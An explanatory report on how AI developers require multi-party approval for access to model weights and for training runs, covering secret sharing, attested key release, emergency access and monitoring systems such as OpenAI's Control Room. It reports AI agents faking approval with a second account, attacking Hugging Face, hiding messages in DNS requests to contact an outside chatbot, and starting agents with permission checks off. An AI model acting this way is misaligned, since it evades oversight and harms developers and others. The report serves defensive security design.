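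Whether an AI reviewer counts as a second party depends on who controls it. If a separate security team sets its instructions and the requester cannot change them, it can block her request much as a colleague could. If she helps train or configure it, she may control both sides of the approval. An AI reviewer is also not deterred by the threat of prison, which may keep a human approver from helping a thief.

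The requester may also be an AI system. Thiergart and colleagues treat models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the developer's network as a distinct kind of insider threat. In 2026, OpenAI wrote that it expected models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. But a developer that asks one model to approve another's request can't assume the two will decide independently, especially if they are copies of the same model.

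A cautious developer could let an AI reviewer block requests but never approve them. A mistake by the model might then delay legitimate work, but it could not let a request through without a person's approval. The human approver might still skim a request because the model had not blocked it, so the system should hide the model's decision until she has recorded her own.

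## How a request to reach model weights is approved

Suppose a frontier model starts giving garbled answers, and an engineer needs to read a file of weights that she suspects is damaged. At a developer with two-party control, she has to request permission each time, and the permission expires automatically.

In 2023, Anthropic proposed that nobody have persistent access to critical systems. Anyone who needed access would ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. The company said that large technology firms already worked this way and that new AI labs could do so without large resources. By May 2025, Anthropic had automated the procedure for model weights, one of the systems the proposal covered. OpenAI had described a similar system, AccessManager, a year earlier.

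### From login to expiry

Taken together, the two companies' accounts give a request six steps:

1. The engineer logs in with her security key. According to Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, she must also use a device that the company manages and has approved for systems containing weights.
2. She asks for a particular resource and states her reason.
3. The system passes the request to a second person. Anthropic requires this person's authorisation at the time of the request. At OpenAI, a written policy for each resource determines who the approvers are, and storage that holds weights requires approval from more than one party.
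4. If the approver agrees, the system gives the engineer's account a temporary permission.
5. She does her work while the system logs what her account does.
6. The permission expires. Without a renewal, an account at OpenAI falls back to its unprivileged state.

Requiring engineers to request access each time makes a stolen account less useful, because the account will probably have no permission attached when an attacker takes it over. The attacker then has to file a request with a plausible reason, and a colleague who may know the engineer will see it. Anthropic also expects the procedure to make monitoring easier, presumably because any reading of the weights without a matching approved request would stand out in the log.

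The third step works only if the second account belongs to a different person. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested models with their normal safeguards removed and open access to the internet. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, models took unprompted action against real targets in ten of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account it controlled to make the change look approved. Anyone can open a second account on a public site. A developer can prevent this by issuing all accounts itself, linking each one to an employee's personnel record, and having the system check that the two accounts belong to different people.

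Even an approver who really is a second person may not look closely at a request. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, often shows an employee a command before running it. Anthropic found that this review seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task, probably because nearly every command employees reviewed was harmless. Approvers may take more care with requests for weights, which are rarer and more serious, but nearly all of those requests will be honest too.

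How long a permission lasts also matters, but neither company publishes this. Anthropic makes privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour, compared with every 12 hours at NIST's strictest grade. A new login proves the engineer's identity again but does not involve the approver. An hour can still be enough to steal a model. A two-terabyte file takes about 27 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second. At 100 megabits per second it takes 44 hours, so a thief with one hour would get about 2% of the file. Short permissions therefore work best alongside limits on how fast data can leave. In 2025, Anthropic called its own limits preliminary and expected to tighten them until a thief could hardly finish copying the weights before someone noticed. The log would also have to total the data copied across sessions, since a patient insider could take a little each time.

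An incident in April 2026 shows the danger of long-lived credentials. According to ai.rud.is, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that programs use to send requests to a model. For roughly two weeks, the key let them run Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, but not read the weights. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of learning about the access.

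### What the companies disclose

OpenAI's account of AccessManager dates from 2024. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets frontier AI laws, still lists multi-party approval for unreleased weights as an example of an access control, but gives no details. In August 2026, after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI tightened security in its research environment. According to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the changes included fewer standing privileges (permissions that stay active when nobody is using them). The announcement did not mention how staff get access to weights.

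| Part of the request | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Physical security key and approved device | Microsoft's identity service, with extra checks on risky sessions |
| Stated reason | Required | Not mentioned |
| Approval | A second employee | More than one party; number not given |
| Duration | Limited; length not given | Limited; length not given |
| Log | Central, with automatic alerts for unusual activity | Detailed logging; methods of detection withheld |
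| Exceptions | The company is working to reduce them | Allowed, with other controls to compensate |

Anthropic applies a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) to its most capable models. These safeguards do not cover "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them. Everyone who can request access to the weights fits that definition. Two-party control may well stop a dishonest engineer in this group, but Anthropic does not claim that ASL-3 protects against her. It does claim protection against outsiders with stolen accounts and employees who have no way to access the weights.

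The exclusion was still in place in August 2026, when Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer could yet defend against sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers, ai.rud.is reports. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the third version of the company's safety policy recommends a stricter standard for the industry as a whole, RAND's SL4, and calls for protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

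In February 2026, Anthropic withheld part of its text on two-party approval for public safety reasons. In August it listed ten security controls, including two-party approval, and redacted its caveats on six without saying which. A company has good reason not to publish its weak points, but an outsider can't tell whether a hidden caveat concerns a rarely used test server or a large group of staff who need no approval.

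Anthropic has not committed itself to this control either. It found the lists of required controls in its earlier policies too rigid, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, instead provides for a public roadmap and regular risk reports. In the roadmap, Anthropic promises to keep its protections at least as rigorous as they are now, but says its tools and methods may change. It also aims to have complete central records of its critical AI development activities by January 2027 and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and models. That goal suggests the records are still incomplete.

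Google DeepMind has published less about its procedure. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels to set goals for models with particular dangerous capabilities. RAND includes multi-party authorisation from SL3 upwards, so a goal of SL3 implies it, but the framework does not explain how Google staff request or approve access.

### Approval that software enforces

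As their makers describe them, AccessManager and Anthropic's system are workflows in which software checks that an approval exists and then changes a permission in the storage system. The storage system opens the file for any account with the right permission, without checking for an approval. An administrator who can edit the approval software or change the permission directly can therefore get access without an approver.

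A developer can reduce this risk by requiring a second person to approve changes to the workflow too. OpenAI requires multi-party approval before new infrastructure code is used. Its automated systems enforce the expected configuration every time the infrastructure changes, usually several times a day. If these systems cover storage permissions, an administrator who secretly gave herself access would lose it within hours, although she might have copied the weights by then. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to its security infrastructure, along with a cryptographic signature that identifies who made each change.

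These measures depend on the people who administer the system that enforces the reviews. Usually one account can change anything in that system, and the cloud operator may have power over that account. The workflow therefore offers little protection against the few people who maintain it. It is still much better than nothing, because it stops an ordinary engineer or an outsider using her account, and it is cheap to run and easy to repair.

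### Keys that need several holders

In a cryptographic split, the developer encrypts the weights and divides control of the decryption key so that no one person can use it. An administrator who changes a permission to reach the weights then gets only an unreadable file.

The classic method is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line but one point does not. Suppose a developer wants any two of three custodians to be able to recover a key, and the key is the number 7. All the arithmetic wraps around at 11, much as hours wrap around at 12, so 13 becomes 2 and 16 becomes 5. The developer chooses a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. The key is the height of the line at x = 0, and each custodian receives a different point:

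- Ana gets the point at x = 1, where y = 10.
- Ben gets the point at x = 2, where y = 13, which wraps to 2.
- Chloe gets the point at x = 3, where y = 16, which wraps to 5.

If Ana and Ben combine their points, y goes from 10 to 2 in one step, so the slope is −8, which wraps to 3. Going back one step from Ana's point gives the key, 10 − 3 = 7. Any other pair can find the key the same way. Ben alone knows only that the line passes through his point. For each possible key from 0 to 10, exactly one slope fits that point, so his share gives him no information about which key is right.

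Real keys are far larger, but the method is the same. For a 3-of-5 quorum, the developer uses a parabola instead of a line, because it takes three points to determine a parabola. In general, an M-of-N quorum needs a curve whose highest power of x is M − 1.

Secret sharing protects the key until someone uses it. The custodians have to combine their shares on some machine, which then holds the whole key. Whoever controls that machine can keep a copy and use it later without the custodians. So can whoever created the key and handed out the shares.

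A hardware security module avoids this weakness. It is a tamper-resistant device that generates and stores the key internally, never reveals it, and uses it only under set rules. Under a 3-of-5 rule, three of the five custodians each present a smart card and enter a PIN, and the module performs the decryption only after verifying all three. Changing the rule or replacing a custodian should require the same quorum, because otherwise a single administrator could issue herself three cards.

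These modules are too slow to decrypt terabytes of weights. A developer would therefore encrypt the weights with a separate data key and use the module only to decrypt that key. Once a server has the data key, it can read every copy of the weights encrypted with that key, even after the approval has expired. Re-encrypting the weights with a new data key protects the developer's own files from then on, but not a copy that a thief has already made.

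Splitting the key therefore best suits weights that nobody needs day to day, such as backups and older models. OpenAI and Anthropic say they encrypt data, but neither has said publicly that decrypting its weights requires more than one key holder.

### Programs that hold the weights all day

Programs use model weights far more often than engineers do. The servers that answer customers load the weights each time they start, and hundreds may start overnight, so a colleague cannot approve each start. Developers therefore give these programs their own accounts with standing permission to load the weights. OpenAI keeps the credentials for such accounts in key management services and lets only authorised programs and users retrieve them.

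This creates a way around the approval process. An engineer who can alter one of these programs, or log in to the server it runs on, can get at the weights without filing a request. Attested key release is meant to close that gap. Attestation, which can confirm the make of a security key, here confirms what software a server is running:

1. As the server starts, its processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads. The fingerprint is a number that changes if anyone alters any part of the software.
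2. The processor signs the fingerprint with a private key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The signed message also includes a fresh challenge from the key service and a new public key that belongs to this server.
3. The key service verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved programs.
4. If it finds a match, it encrypts the weights' decryption key with the server's public key, so that no other machine can open it.
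5. The server decrypts the weights in protected memory, which the machine's administrators cannot read.

If the engineer adds a line of code that copies the weights elsewhere, the program's fingerprint changes and the server gets no key. Two people must agree before a new version of the program goes on the list of approved versions, and after that it can start as often as needed without further approval.

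The approvers now have to understand code, because a fingerprint identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe. If they overlook a hidden export function, the server will receive the key every time. Whoever approves a training run faces the same difficulty. The method also depends on the chip manufacturer, whose signature is the basis for trusting everything else, and on there being no flaws that would let an attacker read the protected memory.

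For AI, the protection has to extend to accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of a model's calculations. In *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, OpenAI called for six new security measures. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"* lists trusted computing for accelerators first. OpenAI called these measures future controls in its account of AccessManager. Anthropic has built prototypes of isolated environments for its main work and plans to run some of its models in such environments soon. In May 2026, it had doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

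AI agents complicate the distinction between people and programs, because an employee can give her permissions to an agent that works without her. ai.rud.is describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic was monitoring neither the employee's AI use nor the agents, so it found out only because of the deletion. Anthropic says that newer controls would very likely have prevented this. The account does not suggest that the agents touched any weights. But if a colleague approves an engineer's request for two hours of access, the approval may also cover any agents she starts in that time, so the colleague should know whether she plans to use any.

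### Emergency access

Approval procedures can fail in an emergency. The only approver on duty may be on a plane, or the fault an engineer is trying to repair may also have taken down the approval software. Companies commonly keep a "break-glass" account for such cases, which bypasses the normal approvals. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published an emergency procedure, but OpenAI writes that exceptions are sometimes vital, provided that other controls compensate for them, and Anthropic listed "exceptions and bypasses" among the things it still had to reduce in 2025.

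If one person can use the emergency "break-glass" account alone, the two-person rule no longer protects anything that the account can reach. A developer can keep a second person involved by requiring two hardware keys, stored in separate safes that different people open. Using the account should trigger an alert that its user cannot switch off, and someone from another team should review the session afterwards. An attacker may cause the emergency, for example by disabling the approval software, so staff should treat such a failure as a possible attack.

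Most emergencies don't require anyone to read the weights. Staff can respond to a suspected theft by cutting off access, and to a crashed service by restarting it. A developer can therefore let one person withdraw access but require two to grant it. OpenAI follows a similar principle when its monitoring detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. The system alerts the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. An insider could abuse the power to stop activity, but that would usually delay the developer's work without exposing its weights.

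With a cryptographic split, nobody can waive the quorum, so the developer has to plan for absent custodians. The table compares three quorums, assuming that each custodian, independently of the others, is reachable 90% of the time and has a 1% chance of being controlled by an attacker.

| Quorum | Chance that enough custodians are reachable | Chance that an attacker controls enough custodians |
|---|---|---|
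| 2-of-2 | 81% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2-of-3 | 97.2% | About 1 in 3,400 |
| 3-of-5 | 99.1% | About 1 in 100,000 |

Adding a third custodian to a pair makes a lockout much less likely but a break-in about three times more likely. The 3-of-5 quorum makes both less likely than the pair does. These figures assume that the custodians are independent. If one network failure can cut off all five, or one administrator can reissue all five cards, the real risks are much higher. If three of the five lose their cards and there is no backup, the developer can never again decrypt the weights.

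### What standards and laws require

RAND introduces the second party at SL3. Its measures at higher levels restrict what the engineer can do after approval, with hardware limits on outgoing data at SL4 and, at SL5, supervision while she works. RAND also advises developers to keep the weights on a few systems, reduce the number of people with access, and use the kind of protected memory that attested key release relies on. The first two of these recommendations should also leave approvers with fewer requests to judge.

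The SL5 draft that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 is stricter about who the second person can be. A custodian who has passed the highest grade of vetting must take part in operations on the weights, so approval from an ordinary teammate would not be enough. A dedicated custodian would probably get more practice at spotting odd requests. But a small group of custodians can become a bottleneck, and an attacker who learns their names knows whom to bribe or threaten.

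California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company, but it lets them choose the controls. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act, is more specific. Signatories should guard against insiders and outsiders, enforce multi-factor authentication for access to unreleased weights, and audit that access at least every six months, although they may use other measures that achieve the same goals. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the publication requirements of both SB 53 and the Code. The framework mentions multi-party approval only as an example, so OpenAI might argue that it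 could drop the control without breaking the framework.

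## How a training run is approved

When an approver authorizes a training run, much of what she would want to inspect does not exist yet, and the run may last for weeks. Permission to read model weights, by contrast, expires soon and covers a file that already exists.

During a run, software feeds the model a batch of data, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this many thousands of times. It periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that a fault does not destroy all the work. Large clusters have frequent faults. If a run uses 10,000 chips and each fails once every three years on average, about nine will fail every day, and any of these failures may force a restart from the last checkpoint. Requiring two people to approve every restart could mean more than 500 approvals in two months. But a restart is also an opportunity to tamper with the run, because the engineer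 who restarts it can point it to different code, different data or a different checkpoint.

Engineers also change runs for good reasons, such as to remove faulty data or fix a bug. Reinforcement learning (RL) makes approval harder because the model produces its own training material. It attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a grader scores the attempts, and software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be another AI model. An approver can inspect the tasks and the grader in advance, but not the attempts.

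### What an approval has to name

An approval for "the July coding run" would cover almost anything that an engineer did under that name. To bind her, it has to identify the run precisely enough for software to detect a departure from it. That requires at least five items:

- **Code:** the exact version, including the settings, identified by a fingerprint like the one used in attested key release.
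- **Data:** a fingerprint of each fixed dataset. For RL, this means the tasks and the grader. If new data will arrive during the run, the approval can name the permitted sources and the filter.
- **Starting weights:** a fingerprint of the checkpoint. Otherwise the engineer could start from a model that already contains a hidden behaviour, and every check on the code and data would still pass.
- **Computing budget:** how many chips the run may use, and for how long.
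- **Permitted tools:** whether the model may execute code, open files or reach the internet while it trains.

The approval should also record which other models generate data or grade attempts, because a fault in one of them can spread to the model being trained. OpenAI wants to be able to trace every use of a misaligned model, including as a grader, so it can undo the effects, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on guidelines the company published in September 2026.

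Two approvers could sign this list with their security keys. The scheduler, which assigns jobs to chips, would then check the actual job against the list at launch and at every restart. If they matched, the run could restart overnight without anyone having to approve it again.

Some settings, such as the learning rate, need a permitted range instead of a fixed value. The learning rate determines how much each training step changes the weights, and engineers often adjust it. The range should be set relative to the value the approvers saw, because repeated changes compound. An engineer who may halve the current rate at any time can cut it to about 3% of the original by halving it five times.

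Suppose two people approve a reinforcement learning run on 2,000 chips for 30 days, which is 1.44 million chip-hours. The model will practise programming and may run code in an isolated environment (a sandbox) without internet access. Engineers may lower the learning rate to a quarter of its starting value.

| Day | What happens | New approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A server fails, and the run restarts from its latest checkpoint | No | The checkpoint comes from the approved run, and nothing else has changed |
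| 9 | An engineer halves the learning rate | No | The new rate is within the range |
| 13 | She corrects one line of the grader | Yes | The grader determines which behaviour the training rewards |
| 18 | She adds tasks that require a web search | Yes | The approval excluded internet access |
| 22 | The security team finds a way out of the sandbox | Yes, and the run should pause until then | The approvers relied on the sandbox |
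| 30 | She asks for ten more days | Yes | The extension exceeds the budget by a third |

The correction on day 13 shows that the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. Changing one line in the grader can alter what the model learns from every later attempt, while replacing a rack of servers may alter nothing. On day 22, the run still matches the signed list, so the scheduler would not detect a problem. The approvers therefore need to write down the assumptions behind their approval, and someone has to tell them when one stops being true. When they receive the request on day 30, they can test a checkpoint instead of guessing how the model will turn out. For this reason, a cautious developer could approve a run ten days at a time.

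### Launching a run and accepting its risk

"Approval" can mean that the scheduler allows a particular account to start a particular job, or that senior executives have judged the run's risks acceptable. An engineer with access to the cluster may be able to start a job that no executive has considered, so the executives' decision constrains her only if the scheduler rejects jobs that lack their approval.

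OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the executive decision to approve a model for continued development and internal use, which the company may do if the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. The company documents its reasons, including the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. The approvers in the example would need this kind of record on day 22. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before its release. A training run happens during the research stage, so a developer could pass both reviews without anyone having approved the launch of a particular run.

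The technical controls that OpenAI and Anthropic have described mostly concern code. Anthropic assigns particular teams to own critical parts of its code and verifies signatures when it builds software. OpenAI requires several people to approve changes to its infrastructure code and restricts who can trigger the automated systems that build and deploy it. Its clusters also automatically limit each job's privileges and network access. These measures make it harder to slip unreviewed code into the systems a run depends on, but none of them requires anyone to approve the run itself. An engineer could still combine reviewed code with data, settings and starting weights that nobody else had seen.

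The nearest public case of someone bypassing such a review involved a chatbot's prompt, the written instructions that a model receives with each conversation, rather than a training run. In May 2025, the AI company xAI said that someone had circumvented its review process and made an unauthorised change to the prompt of its chatbot Grok. Changing a prompt does not alter the model's weights, and the company can restore the old text at once. An unauthorised change to a training run would be harder to reverse, because its effects would be spread through the weights. The developer would have to find a checkpoint from before the change and repeat the training from there. The change would also be harder to notice, because nobody can read a set of weights the way they can read a prompt.

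### OpenAI's conditions in 2026

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided separately whether each workload could safely resume. Jobs that execute model-written code now need stronger isolation, and a single compromise should no longer be enough for a job to reach the internet. Monitoring had previously covered only some runs with tools. OpenAI made it compulsory for all RL training and evaluation with tools on models at least as capable as Sol, and estimated that it would take roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use to produce their output.

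In August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have critical cyberattack capabilities. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), an internal policy had committed the company to pausing development at that threshold, and it had never before paused development over safety concerns. For two weeks, it halted RL on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller runs provided evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. An advance commitment has an advantage over an ordinary approval because it is made before anyone knows whose run it will stop.

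OpenAI's August conditions specify the environment a training run needs but not who must approve it. The announcement did not specify who cleared each workload or whether one person could do so alone.

In September, a model in training contacted an outside chatbot by hiding messages in DNS requests, which look up the network addresses of domain names, and OpenAI paused training again. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a term from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI applies the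 idea earlier, during training, so the argument has to cover what the model might do while it learns.

卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, describes the procedure:

1. The training team explains how it will discourage harmful behaviour, contain the model and monitor it.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
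3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
4. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, the company activates a plan to pause all the affected runs.

The dissenting report addresses a weakness of ordinary approvals, in which the approver often has little information beyond the requester's own account. The individual veto is also stronger than a majority vote. But two of the three named reviewers lead research, and they may want the run to go ahead as much as the team does. It is also unclear whether a veto would withstand pressure from executives. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reports that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees warned about poorly monitored tests and executives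 answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible.

The guidelines also have gaps in coverage. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they apply only to RL, which leaves out the earlier stage in which a model learns from existing text. OpenAI refers to documentation before "continuing" a run, whereas 卜 writes "starting or continuing". The difference may be loose wording, but a rule that covered only continuing would let a team start a run before justifying it. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration, although IT之家 reports that the company has begun to implement the recommendations. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubted that the recommendations would be enough but thought that full implementation would be "miles ahead" of current practice.

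OpenAI has since built a system that connects the two kinds of approval more closely. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report, describes Control Room, a central service that gives every research task its own identifier. Any task in which the model acts as an agent needs an approved safety justification. Before a model produces an answer, the software running it checks with Control Room that the task has permission, so an engineer who can start a job on the cluster gets no output from the model if someone has withdrawn that permission.

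This check seems to be the closest public equivalent to a scheduler that enforces a risk decision. It can stop RL runs because they cannot proceed without the model's answers. A run that only learns from existing text produces no answers, so the check as described would not stop it. It is also unclear how many people approve a justification, and whether the identifier is tied to particular code and data. If the identifier is not, an engineer could get permission for one experiment and then run another under the same identifier.

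Training resumed on 1 October, without internet access. Singh reported later that month, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, that the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Under the September guidelines, someone has to judge whether such a discovery undermines the safety case of any run in progress, much as in the example on day 22.

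### Several people to start, one to stop

The argument for treating starting and stopping differently is that wrongly stopping a run is easier to undo. The developer can usually resume from a checkpoint, whereas if it wrongly starts or continues a run, the model may break into other companies' systems, which nobody can undo. Suppose that each of the 2,000 chips in the earlier example costs $3 an hour and the software saves a checkpoint every hour. A false alarm that halts the run for 12 hours wastes $72,000 in idle chips and at most $6,000 of lost work. These losses are substantial, but they are less than 2% of the cost of the whole run, which is over $4 million.

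The number of reviewers who must agree to stop a training run greatly affects the chance that a dangerous run is stopped. Suppose three reviewers watch a run, each has a 60% chance of recognising a real danger, and they judge independently. If any one of them can stop the run, the chance that someone does is about 94%. If two must agree, it falls to 65%, and if all three must agree, to 22%. However, letting any one reviewer stop a run also causes more false alarms. If each reviewer would wrongly object to 5% of harmless runs, this rule would interrupt about 14% of them.

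Requiring every reviewer's approval to start a run and letting any reviewer stop it are the same rule applied at different times. In both cases, the run proceeds only if no reviewer objects. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed a similar arrangement for four groups involved in safety decisions. All four would have to approve continuing development past a checkpoint, and each would have a "big red button" to halt it in an emergency. The post cites the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers could advise against the launch but could not veto it. It also warns that such a structure is easy to ignore if the company is not committed to it.

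At OpenAI, another model also monitors each frontier model in training and can instruct Control Room to halt the task, according to The Insider. The monitored model then stops producing output within 35 seconds. OpenAI hopes to eliminate this delay, which occurs because the software running the model briefly stores each permission instead of checking again for every answer. If Control Room fails, all requests to frontier research models are refused until it recovers. An attacker who disables Control Room can therefore halt research but cannot make a model run without the check.

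In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a concern. Its teams then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a model could keep working for an hour after the concern was detected. Under the September guidelines, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time.

Restarting a frontier training run after a safety stop should require the same approvals as launching it, so that the engineer whose run was stopped cannot restart it alone. OpenAI has tested a monitor that pauses long sessions in which employees use a model for their own work, then lets the user decide whether to continue. That may be reasonable for everyday tasks, where most alarms are false and the user understands the work best, but an engineer whose frontier run was stopped also has the strongest reason to call the alarm false.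 Restarts after a server failure should not need those approvals, so the scheduler has to record why each run stopped.

Allowing one person to stop a training run invites abuse. A disgruntled employee could halt a rival team's run every night, and managers might respond by removing everyone's ability to stop a run alone. The developer can instead log who stopped each run and why, and have someone from another team investigate a pattern of groundless stops. The investigation should come after the stop, because requiring a convincing explanation first would delay urgent stops. Staff who stop a run in good faith need the same career protection as approvers who refuse requests.

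### Giving outsiders a key

A developer's own reviewers all work for a company that wants to finish the run, an interest that an outside approver would not directly share. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes giving this role to a government regulator, based on the US system for certifying aircraft types. Before a run above some large computing threshold, the developer would need a Training Authorization specifying the model's details, the timetable, the expected growth in capabilities, and verified safety and security measures. The regulator would monitor the training and agree with the developer on the tests the model must pass before release.

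Aviation is an encouraging precedent. *Certified Safe* notes that only two people had died on American commercial flights since 2010, with over ten million flights a year. But engineers can predict how an aircraft will fly much better than what a model will be able to do, so the proposal has the regulator and the developer estimate capabilities at checkpoints during the run. Training runs also change constantly, and the regulator could hardly approve every repair to a grader. It would probably approve limits for the run and the developer's own procedure for changes within them, which would leave much of the daily control with the company.

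*Certified Safe* recognises that a computing threshold may cover safe models, and that a developer could quietly use an unapproved model internally. A developer could also get around a threshold that applied to each run separately. It could train a model with 60% of the permitted computing power, save the weights, and start a second run from them with another 60%. The regulator could prevent this by counting all the computing power used to produce the starting weights towards the second run's total, provided it could trust the developer's records of those weights.

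The outside approver could be an industry body instead of a government. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027. Such a body would probably understand training runs better than a new regulator, and could act sooner. But the companies whose runs it judged would have created it, and it is not yet clear whether it would approve individual runs.

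Some proposals would build approval into the chips, because a regulator's refusal does not physically stop a cluster from running. The developer would submit the signed list describing its run, and several parties, such as the developer, a regulator and perhaps a foreign government, would each add a digital signature. The chips would check for enough valid signatures, count the calculations they performed, and stop when they reached the approved budget. The developer would need new signatures to continue. Outside approval would then be a physical requirement for the run, even if all the developer's executives had agreed to break the rules.

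The chips would still check much less than a human approver could. They could verify a signature and count calculations, but they couldn't detect poisoned training data. A developer could also try to disguise a training run as ordinary use of a finished model, since both use largely the same arithmetic. Older chips without the mechanism would remain in use for years.

Choosing the quorum would be a political decision as well as a technical one. If every party had to sign, any one of them could hold up a run for reasons unrelated to safety, including commercial or military rivalry. If three signatures out of four were enough, no single party could block a run, but the developer could go to the three most willing parties. Changes to the chips' security software would need the same quorum as the runs, as with a hardware security module. Otherwise, the manufacturer could remove the signature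 check by itself.

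## What independence means and how to measure it

The number of obstacles an attacker faces depends on whether the parties who must approve an action are independent. For example, a developer, a regulator and a foreign government might all have to sign before a training run can start. If all three keep their signing keys with the same cloud provider, an attacker may need to compromise only that provider instead of three separate parties.

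Two factors from different categories can also fail together. If an engineer keeps her PIN on a note in the same bag as her security key, a thief who takes the bag gets both. But two factors from the same category can be fairly independent. Two security keys kept in separate buildings, under different administrators, may be harder for one person to obtain than a key and a PIN that the same help desk can replace.

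### The statistical definition

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), use the standard statistical definition of independence. Two events are independent if knowing that one has happened does not change the probability of the other, or P(A|B) = P(A), where P(A|B) is the probability of A given that B has happened. The probability of both is then the product of their separate probabilities.

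Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance each year of getting an engineer's key and a 2% chance of getting her PIN. If these events are independent, his chance of getting both is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500. But suppose she keeps the PIN on a note in the same bag as the key, so that if he gets the key, he has a 90% chance of also getting the PIN. His chance of getting both is then 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018, which is 45 times higher, even though each factor by itself is as hard to get as before.

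Independence can also fail without any event that affects both factors at once. Suppose half the staff are careful and have a 0.2% chance of losing each factor in a year, while the other half are careless and have a 3.8% chance. The average is still 2%. But even if each person's two losses are unrelated, the chance that a randomly chosen employee loses both is about 0.07%, nearly twice the 0.04% you would get by multiplying the averages. If someone has lost her key, she is more likely to be one of the careless ones, and so more likely to have lost her PIN too.

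### How a small common cause dominates

A common cause is a single event or controller that defeats several factors or parties at once. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

A simple calculation shows how much a common cause matters. Suppose each of two factors fails with probability p, and a share b of these failures comes from events that defeat both factors. The probability of such an event is bp. Each factor also fails separately with probability (1 − b)p, so the probability that both fail separately is ((1 − b)p)². Adding the two gives the approximate probability that both factors fail:

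bp + ((1 − b)p)²

The table uses p = 0.02 and adds a third factor with the same common cause. These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has published measured values for the controls on model weights.

| Share of failures with a common cause (b) | Both of two factors fail | All of three factors fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0004 (1 in 2,500) | 0.000008 (1 in 125,000) |
| 0.02 | 0.0008 (1 in 1,300) | 0.0004 (1 in 2,500) |
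| 0.1 | 0.0023 (1 in 430) | 0.0020 (1 in 500) |
| 1 | 0.02 (1 in 50) | 0.02 (1 in 50) |

If one failure in ten has a common cause, both factors fail together almost six times as often as they would if they were independent. Adding a third factor then helps very little, because the common cause defeats it too. If all three factors were independent, adding the third would make a break-in 50 times less likely.

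The calculation also suggests that a developer should spend its money on reducing common failures. With b = 0.1, halving the common failures reduces the chance of a double failure by 43%, while halving the separate failures of both factors reduces it by about 10%. Common causes matter more when the factors are stronger. If each factor fails 0.1% of the time, a 10% share of common failures makes a double failure about 100 times more likely than if the failures were independent.

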